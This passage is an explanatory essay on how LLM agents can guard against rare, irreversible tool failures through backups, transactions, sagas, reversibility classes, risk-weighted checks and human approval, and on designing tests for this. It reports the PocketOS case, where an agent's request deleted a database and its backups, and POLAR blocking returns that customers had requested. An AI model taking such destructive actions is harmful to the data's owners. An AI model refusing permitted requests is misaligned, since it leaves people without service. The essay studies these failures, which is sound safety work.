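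The most practical objection to requiring a safe continuation is that almost every action could conceivably end in disaster, so the agent would never do anything. Camacho and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with ProbPRP, whose bans can be too strict when some risk is unavoidable, because a banned action may be part of the only route to the goal. They added a final pass that lifts the bans and fills the remaining gaps in the plan as well as it can, which in the best cases raised the chance of success by 30%. On five of seven exploding-blocks problems, the finished planner matched or came within one percentage point of the best known success rate. It fell 8 and 12 points short on the other two.

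An agent could follow the same order. It would first look for a route that it can continue after every serious outcome. If it found none, it would weigh the remaining risk or ask a person. Automatically lifting the bans makes sense in a competition, where a failed trial has no consequences beyond that trial, but an agent with access to live data can also leave the job undone.

The extra work that caution requires also depends on how many steps need it. In a task with 100 steps, a backup before every step doubles the work. If only five of the steps can destroy anything, backing up before those five adds 5%.

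## Can backups, undo and checks make replanning safe?

The two tire problems from 2004 suggest a remedy that doesn't require changing the planner. FF-Replan planned the same way in both, but it reached the goal in all 30 trials when it could call for a spare tire and in only 7 of 30 when it couldn't. An agent that can undo everything it does loses only time when it ignores a bad outcome. Whoever runs the environment can therefore avoid much of the need for better planning by making actions reversible.

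Suppose the company's database copies the customer table before every change and gives the agent a command to restore the copy. The agent still assumes that every conversion works, so it converts the table in place. When a conversion destroys the data, the agent replans, finds the restore command and tries again. This takes 1.04 steps on average, the same as the careful plan takes after its copying step, which the database now does for the agent.

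In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) argue more generally that reversibility limits how far an agent can adapt. They consider users who change their minds while an agent is working. If the agent has only read files or made changes it can exactly reverse, it can easily go back. If it has sent an invitation, it has to send a correction, and if it has settled a payment, it may be unable to meet the new request. A better planner can't change this afterwards, so they recommend changing the tools, for example by adding ways to cancel an action.

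In one experiment, a language model planned events, arranged travel and published reports with simulated tools, and the user then contradicted something it had already done. An agent that went back only to the earliest conflicting action discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, against 11.41 for one that started over. The quality of the results was about the same (3.07 and 3.17 out of 5). The agent could compensate for the action involved in each conflict, so the experiment shows how little completed work is lost when actions can be undone.

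### Saving the old state

The simplest mechanism is to save the old state, confirm that the copy exists, and only then act. Waghmare and Sufi built a classifier that lowers an action's risk rating only after it gets that confirmation. When they made the save fail in a test, their setup did not make the edit.

Restoring a saved copy can erase work that other people have done since it was made. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had someone else edit it afterwards, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. Restoring the whole saved file erased the other person's work every time. Restoring only files that no one had changed since the agent's edit protected that work but left the agent's edit in place. Merging the saved, edited and current versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when they were in different paragraphs, but the merge could not be completed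 when they were on the same line.

The same problem would arise if a conversion erased the consent column and nobody noticed for a week. Restoring the whole table would delete the records of customers added that week. Copying back only the lost column would work if the database still has the old copy. An automatic backup helps even when the agent's goal never mentioned the column, but only if someone notices the loss.

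The copy also has to be stored where the action can't delete it. PocketOS had recent backups, but the request that deleted its database also deleted them.

### Transactions and compensating actions

A database transaction groups several changes so that they all take effect or none do. An agent could convert the customer table inside a transaction, count the records, check the columns, and then either commit the changes or roll them back. It wouldn't need to know how often conversions go wrong, because it would check the result before committing. A rollback can't undo changes that are already committed. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a database tool committed each update before returning a result, so the later rollback command had no open transaction to cancel.

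Transactions also can't undo effects that have already left the system. *Cordon* (2026), a transaction system for language-model agents, separates local changes, which it can roll back, from effects that outsiders can see, such as messages. Software has to delay, audit or compensate for those effects.

Long tasks often involve several services that don't share a transaction. Database researchers proposed the saga pattern for such cases in 1987. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga breaks a long job into small transactions, each with a compensating action that undoes its effects. An agent would use it like this:

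1. Before starting, it pairs each action with a compensating one, such as a charge with a refund.
2. It carries out the actions in order and records what each compensation will need, such as the payment number.
3. If it can't finish, it runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

The order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. An agent that opened an account and then charged it has to refund the charge before it closes the account.

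*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng) applies the pattern to groups of language-model agents that plan together. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it builds the workflow, so it plans for failure before the first action. *Robust Agent Compensation* points out that a language model has to find the right compensating tool and its inputs, and can get either wrong. *POLAR* also describes STRATUS, a system that repairs faults in cloud services. STRATUS makes its changes in limited batches, records them on a stack, and uses a measure of the fault's severity to decide whether to keep or undo each batch.

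Few agents have anything like this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Sorting actions by how an agent can undo them

An agent that relies on undo has to know which actions can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes of actions. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
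|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a table | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved state that no outsider has seen | Editing a private file after saving it | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Booking a room with a cancellation fee | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access | Ask each time |
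| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Emailing a customer | Never act alone |

A draft classification covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to tools. Of the 203 tools that change anything, it lists 115 as irreversible.

The protocol already lets a tool's author attach hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi could translate these hints into classes for 481 of the tools, and 118 of those classes differed from their own labels. An agent that followed the hints would use 20 tools without asking for approval when, according to the labels, it should ask, and 14 of those 20 were labeled irreversible. For another 41 tools, it would ask when, according to the labels, it didn't need to.

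These figures measure disagreement with draft labels written with help from an AI system, so they aren't error rates. One of the paper's two authors reviewed 148 of the labels, mostly by approving AI suggestions in batches, and matched the draft on only 75. Nearly all the other ratings were stricter than the draft. The paper states that its evidence doesn't establish that the registry is accurate, that real harm decreases or that recovery is generally reliable.

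The right class can also depend on circumstances that aren't clear from a tool's name. The documented way of undoing a commit in Git worked in ordinary cases but lost information when a merge was in progress. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

A more basic gap is that Waghmare and Sufi's classes describe only calls that succeed as requested, and explicitly leave out tool malfunctions. A command that converts the table could therefore get a mild class because another command converts it back, even though one conversion in 200 destroys the data. Like a determinized model, the class describes only the nominal outcome. A full copy of the table would protect against the accident, but the classification alone gives the agent no reason to make one.

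### Looking for an undo before acting

POLAR, the system that Kang and colleagues built, refuses an action unless it can find a way back. A person first lists how each tool's effects can be reversed or compensated for. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR searches this list for a sequence of actions that would undo it and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. A step that exactly reverses the call keeps the confidence *w* that the person assigned to it, a compensating step scores *w* × (1 − loss), and an irreversible effect scores 0. The sequence is only as good as its weakest step:

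$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

POLAR blocks the call if the score is below 0.80. If the list gives a cancellation a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.2, the score is 0.76, so POLAR blocks the booking.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Retail scores mostly fell, and gpt-oss-120b dropped from 0.46 to 0.21. In the retail tasks, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges because their effects reach outside the system, and refusing returns that customers requested plausibly lowered the scores.

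POLAR's search for a way to undo an action may not have caused its gains on the airline tasks. One restricted version had no usable way to undo anything on those tasks, so it blocked nearly every change. It still gained 0.087, against 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. The comparison is rough because each version had its own baseline run, but it shows no advantage for the search over simply refusing changes. Kang and colleagues also never carried out the recovery sequences, and task scores don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented. Like the reversibility classes, POLAR starts from the action's intended effect.

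### Weighing the risk of each call

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, propose a way of deciding how much scrutiny each call deserves. They call this selective execution. The system estimates the probability *p* that a proposed call is wrong and the harm *c* if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then compares several options, including acting at once, checking first, trying the call in a sandbox (an isolated copy) and asking a person. Each option *m* has a cost:

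$$J(m) = \gamma_m\, p\, c + \lambda\, k(m) + \mu\, q(m)$$

Here γ is the share of errors that get through despite the option, *k* is the computing it takes, *q* is the burden on the user, and λ and μ convert *k* and *q* into the same units as harm. The system picks the option with the lowest total among those that suit the action. For example, it can try an action in a sandbox only if the action is reversible or has a trial mode.

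Zhang and colleagues use λ = 0.02 and μ = 0.015 in a worked example. The table applies those weights and their values for the other terms to the customer-table conversion, with *p* = 0.005 and the maximum harm of 1.

| Option | Errors that get through | Cost *J* |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 100% | 0.005 |
| Check first | 42% | 0.022 |
| Try it in a sandbox | 15% | 0.033 |
| Ask a person | 4% | 0.054 |

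CASEL would convert the table without any precaution. With these weights, checking is worthwhile only if the call has more than a 3.4% chance of being wrong. This is true however valuable the data are, because harm can't exceed 1. An agent with a 2% chance of deleting the wrong storage volume would also go ahead.

The weights cause part of the problem. If a harm of 1 stands for losing 1,000 steps, a precaution that takes one step should carry a penalty of 0.001, not 0.02. The agent would then make a backup that removed all the risk, because the penalty would be 0.001, against an expected penalty of 0.005 for acting at once. The break-even loss is 1/0.005 = 200 steps, close to the 197 from the full calculation. But one scale has to fit every tool. If the scale stops at 1,000 steps, the system counts the loss of a table worth a million steps as only 1,000.

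The other part of the problem is that Zhang and colleagues define *p* as the probability that the call is invalid, for example because it breaks a policy or doesn't fit the current state of the system. Converting the table is the correct call even though it sometimes ends badly, so a check would find nothing wrong with it. A trial on a copy would expose a bug that this table always triggers, but if the failure is random, a successful trial is weak evidence that the next run will succeed. CASEL is better suited to mistakes like the PocketOS deletion, where the agent was probably wrong about what it was deleting.

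Zhang and colleagues tested CASEL in a simulation of 20-step tasks. A task counted as harmful if it included at least one wrong action with a harm of 0.45 or more.

| Rule | Harmful tasks | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 0% |
| Extra scrutiny for the most uncertain calls | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Extra scrutiny for the highest *p* × *c* | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 8.7% |
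| CASEL, limited to checking | 15.5% | 0% |

The second row and the last three all used the same amount of computing. Multiplying probability by harm clearly worked better than looking at uncertainty alone, and much of CASEL's advantage came from matching the precaution to how reversible the action was. But Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each precaution works instead of measuring it. When they halved the assumed effectiveness, the share of harmful tasks rose to 21.0%. Errors were also common in the simulation. When nothing was checked, about 29% of tasks finished without an error, which implies an error rate of around 6% per action, far above one in 200.

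### When the undo fails

Compensating actions can fail. If a saga has ten steps and each compensation works 99% of the time, the agent can undo the whole job only 90% of the time. Backups can also fail. A copy that fails to restore one time in 50 lowers the chance of losing the customer table from 0.51% to 0.01%. The remaining expected loss is about 0.1 steps if the table is worth 1,000 steps, but about 100 steps if it is worth a million. In the second case, testing the copy first is well worth the trouble.

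*UndoBench* also tested a system that keeps its own log of changes and uses it to recover when a service carries out a request but the confirmation gets lost. Plain retrying recovered in 42.8% of the tasks that the agent could otherwise complete, and the log raised this only to 43.9%. The system couldn't query the service to find out what had happened and had no compensating actions. The agents ran on two small models, but a larger model with the same log would lack the same information.

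*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint can repeat actions that outsiders have already seen, unless a record shows which ones it has already taken.

### When the safeguard is a person

Asking a person first works for actions that can't be undone, but people stop reading the requests if they come too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts.

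CASEL's formula doesn't account for this, because it sets the share of errors a person misses at 4% whether that person sees two requests a day or two hundred. Sorting actions by reversibility may not reduce the number of requests. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs without any attack, their guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a rule that asks before every write. The guard caught more harmful actions in runs with an attack, though, because it also treated visits to web pages as possible leaks.

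Letting Anthropic's coding agent act freely inside a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, according to a company figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The paper adds that a sandbox protects users only if someone has set it up correctly.

Another approach pauses the agent only when something specific is missing. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) puts a layer of software between the model and its tools. The layer stops a tool call if a required detail is absent, the agent can't confirm the current state, or the user hasn't authorized the action. The agent then asks for the detail, runs one limited check, or seeks approval. Across seven models and 144 simulated scenarios, the layer stopped 87.5% to 91% of the hazardous actions and let 75% to 92% of the authorized ones through. Instructions in the prompt had less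 predictable effects. GPT-4o completed 79% of the authorized tasks without any instructions about when to pause, 4% with instructions alone, and 92% with the software layer.

None of the three conditions protects against bad luck, though. An agent that has every detail, has checked the table and has the owner's permission would meet all three and convert the table without a copy.

### What the agent still has to plan for

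Undo doesn't help an agent decide when to take an irreversible step. Suppose a migration has five steps, and one of them emails customers to say that their records have moved. Each of the other four has a 5% chance of failing in a way that ends the job. If the agent sends the email first, customers have a 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5% chance of receiving a false message. If it sends the email last, they receive it only after everything else has worked. Both orders take five steps, so a planner that expects every step to succeed has no reason to prefer either.

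The company could enforce the safer order by holding all outgoing messages until the job is complete. That fails when the agent needs a reply to finish the job, for instance if customers must confirm their addresses before the conversion. The agent then has to send the message first and consider what it will tell customers if the conversion fails.

A robot has even fewer ways to recover from a mistake. A learned-model agent can reset its simulator, but it can't restore a broken motor from a saved copy. Waghmare and Sufi mention research in which reinforcement-learning agents learn to return to a safe state and avoid places they can't reliably leave. That works best where the agent has practised returning, and a robot that has never fallen off a ledge hasn't practised recovering from a fall. The owner can put railings along the ledges they know about, but at any other ledge the robot needs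 a model that predicts the fall.

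## Would current tests reveal the fault?

To show whether an agent plans for rare accidents, such as a robot falling off a ledge, a test needs actions with random results. If an action has only one possible result, an agent is right to expect it. The test also needs some bad results that the agent can't undo, because otherwise ignoring them only wastes time.

Researchers seldom sort tests this way. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) classifies test environments by eight attributes, which include whether actions have deterministic results but not whether the agent can repair damage. Its nondeterministic category is also broad. Of the three examples, only the slippery version of Frozen Lake has random outcomes with fixed odds. The other two send agents onto the live web, which the paper counts as nondeterministic because it is so hard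 to model.

The reversibility ratio that Zhai and colleagues propose could help with the second question. It runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on a task's tools, so a test designer can calculate it before running any agent. The designer would have to count an action's rare effects as well as its intended one.

### Where existing tests fall

Wang and colleagues' database questions have no random results, and the agent can always recover from the disabled function by taking another route.

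Many tool-use tests also exclude bad luck. *Aegis* (2025) describes airline, retail and file-system tests that define a correct sequence of calls and a correct final state for each task. Some commands, such as deleting a file, may be permanent, but an agent that makes the expected calls gets the expected results. An agent that made a backup outside the expected sequence would get no credit for it, and the backup might count as an error.

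In a second group of tests, mistakes are permanent but outcomes don't depend on chance. *When to ASK* (2026) uses Frozen Lake with slipping switched off, so an agent falls into a hole only by walking into one. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) includes a prompt that describes one action in ScienceWorld, a text game of science experiments, as irreversible. The action is naming the object the task is about, which the agent can do only once. Safety tests often work similarly. In the threat model of *SafeAgent* (2025), irreversible harm follows from an unsafe action, such as a command that deletes every file. The command always has the same effect, so the danger is in choosing it.

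Deng and colleagues ran tests in which actions fail at random, but most of the failures can be repaired. Besides Blocksworld and the household tasks, the tests include an online shop with random network delays, where a click fails if the delay exceeds 10 seconds. Such failures may be rare, but the agent can presumably click again.

In slippery Frozen Lake, moves have random results, and a fall ends the attempt. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) tests language models on the game with and without slipping. But slips aren't rare, since two moves in three slide sideways.

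Deng and colleagues' travel tasks come closer to testing for this fault because some delays are rare and can spoil the rest of the trip, but the scores don't measure whether an agent prepared for them. In Mansoor and colleagues' office tasks, random timeouts led to duplicate emails that couldn't be unsent, but the timeouts were frequent, and the agent caused the harm by retrying.

| | The agent can repair a bad result | A bad result lasts |
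|---|---|---|
| Results aren't random | Database questions with a disabled function | Frozen Lake without slipping, the one-time action in ScienceWorld, safety tests with dangerous commands |
| Results are random | Blocksworld, cooking and shopping with failing actions | Slippery Frozen Lake, office tasks with timeouts, travel with delays (in part) |

None of these tests gives a tool-using agent an ordinary action that in rare cases does permanent damage, then measures whether the agent prepared for that damage. A brief literature search found no other test that does, though one may exist.

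Among current tests, the closest match is the Frozen Lake test in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026). Jev is a commercial model that picks from fixed options instead of writing text. The test includes a lake without slipping, a version that states the hazard, and a scripted agent that plans as if the ice weren't slippery. Jev almost never moved away from the goal to avoid a hole, and the open language model Qwen failed in the same way.

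A planner that ignores slips would behave like this, but so would an agent that heads for the goal without planning. Qwen also had its reasoning switched off. Jev did choose the best action in 90% of its Blackjack decisions, so it can handle at least one game of chance, perhaps because there is so much published advice on Blackjack.

### Why a replanner should take the test too

A test can have random results and dead ends and still reveal little about whether a planner reasons about risk. Five of the nine domains in the 2006 planning competition had dead ends, and the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan, which makes no attempt to avoid them, had the highest success rate in three of the five. Yoon and colleagues think this was mainly because it handled large problems better than its competitors. Since FF-Replan got its score without reasoning about risk, another planner that matched it wouldn't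 have shown that it does.

Yoon and colleagues suggested that designers of future competitions use a replanner to help find problems on which it does badly. The same idea would work for language-model agents. Before testing any model on a benchmark, a researcher could run a simple script that assumes every call works and replans after an error.

In a good test, the careless planner scores clearly below the best policy and clearly above an incompetent agent. On the slippery lake, it does barely better than an agent that moves at random.

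The first gap is hard to find because accidents are rare. On the customer table, a replanner that converts in place succeeds in 99.5% of runs, and a careful agent succeeds in all of them. A designer who chose problems by success rate would probably discard this one, even though converting in place takes three times as many steps on average when a loss counts as 1,000 steps. The test therefore has to record which route the agent chose as well as how the run ended.

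### A pair of tasks that differ in one sentence

To test whether an agent cares about repairability, the two tasks it is given should be identical except for whether it can repair the unlikely result. In their work on CASEL, Zhang and colleagues instead contrast a search with an irreversible transfer, each with a 20% chance of error. An agent that takes more care over the transfer may just be reacting to the word "transfer".

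The two tire problems from 2004 were nearly such a pair. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) made controlled changes to risky scenarios for language-model agents and compared each agent's behavior with its behavior in the original. When oversight before the action was removed, 52.3% of the cases that had been safe became unsafe. Gumaan built a simulated office instead of using a public benchmark, because the experiment needed a report of failure, a report of success and a neutral report for the same call.

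A test of the fault could use the customer table. Each step takes a minute, and the user wants the job done quickly. If the agent loses the table, staff will need 1,000 minutes to enter the records again. The agent can convert the table at once or copy it first, and one conversion in 200 destroys the data. The documentation differs in one sentence:

- **Repairable version:** the database keeps the previous version of every table, and a command restores it in one minute.
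- **Permanent version:** the database keeps only the current version of every table.

Copying the table first wastes about a minute in the repairable version but saves about four minutes on average in the permanent version, as in the original example. An agent that weighs outcomes should therefore copy the table only in the permanent version.

Each version should come in two forms, one that states the odds of losing the table and one that leaves the agent to rely on the common knowledge that conversions sometimes go wrong. Existing Frozen Lake prompts differ in this way. Gross and colleagues gave their models the probability of moving as intended. The prompt in *RAGEN* (2025) includes a warning about unintended moves but no odds, and the one in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) includes an instruction to plan for slips. But these tests used different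 models and setups, so comparing their scores wouldn't show what difference stating the odds makes.

The time pressure is needed too, because without it copying is sensible in all four cases and the choice reveals little. The prompt should also describe the present state correctly and contain no rule about backups. That rules out two of the four explanations for the database deletions, namely that the agent was wrong about the present state and that it broke an instruction.

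Two scripted agents would serve as references. One assumes the nominal outcome, converts at once in every version, and uses the restore command if it has one. The other solves the full model. A language model would also do two control tasks, one in which every conversion works and one in which the user asks for a copy. If it can't make a copy when asked, its failure to make one unprompted isn't evidence of how it treats risk.

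For a learned-model agent, the pair could be a ledge above a carpet, where the robot can climb back up, and the same ledge above a cliff. Instead of being told the odds, the agent would get training data with plenty of falls.

### What to measure, and in how many runs

Counting disasters is a slow way to test for rare ones. An agent needs about 600 tries to be 95% sure of seeing an outcome of probability 0.005, and a researcher needs as many clean runs to rule out a disaster rate of 0.5%. For any small rate *p*, the number of runs is

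$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

After *n* runs without a disaster, the true disaster rate is probably below 3/*n*, because a higher rate would have produced at least one disaster about 95% of the time or more. After 100 clean runs the rate could still be 3%, and an agent that always converts in place has a 60% chance of completing 100 runs without losing a table.

The agent's route is visible in every run. If it copies the table in 18 of 20 permanent runs and 2 of 20 repairable ones, the difference is obvious after 40 runs. Smaller differences take more runs to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% requires about 93 runs of each version, or 186 in total, which is still far fewer than 600.

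One run of each version wouldn't be enough, because language models often behave differently when they repeat a task. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) notes that results on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, can vary substantially between runs with the same input.

Some agents will quit instead of doing the job. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which tested 12 models on 144 high-stakes scenarios, treats quitting as a sign that an agent has recognized a serious risk. When a matched pair of tasks differs in whether the bad result is permanent, quitting is informative only if it happens more often in the permanent version, because an agent that quits both is reluctant to do the job at all.

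Shang and colleagues score whether an agent's reasoning mentions a risk separately from whether its action is safe, and it would be useful to do the same here. But the written reasoning is weaker evidence than the choice, because the agent may make its decision before its reasoning reflects it.

### What each pattern would mean

| What the agent does | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Copies only in the permanent version, with or without stated odds | It weighs the outcome |
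| Copies only in the permanent version, and only when the prompt states the odds | The outcome was missing from its plan |
| Converts at once in all four cases, but passes the control tasks | It doesn't weigh the outcome, even when the prompt states it |
| Copies in all four cases | It has a general habit of caution |
| Fails the control tasks | It can't do the job, so its choices say nothing about risk |

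An agent with the second pattern may have had the information that conversions can destroy data and only needed a reminder. To find out, a researcher could ask the same model what might go wrong with the conversion, in a separate session so that the question can't influence the choice. If the answer mentions data loss, the model had the information but left it out of its plan; otherwise, it may lack the information.

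Agents with the third pattern could be ignoring only rare outcomes, or all outcomes except the most likely one. Raising the stated odds of losing the table would distinguish these cases. An agent that weighs outcomes correctly should start making copies once the risk passes about 0.1%. One that starts only at 20% considers risk but gives small risks too little weight. An agent using most-likely-outcome determinization would still convert the table without copying it first, even with a 40% chance of losing it.

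The first pattern also has a rival explanation. Advice to back up a database is common, so a model may have learned when people follow it without itself comparing outcomes. Researchers could check this by giving the agent the same choice in an unfamiliar setting, such as an invented machine with stated odds of permanent failure and a one-minute precaution. If the agent protects the database table but not the machine, it has probably learned a rule about databases.
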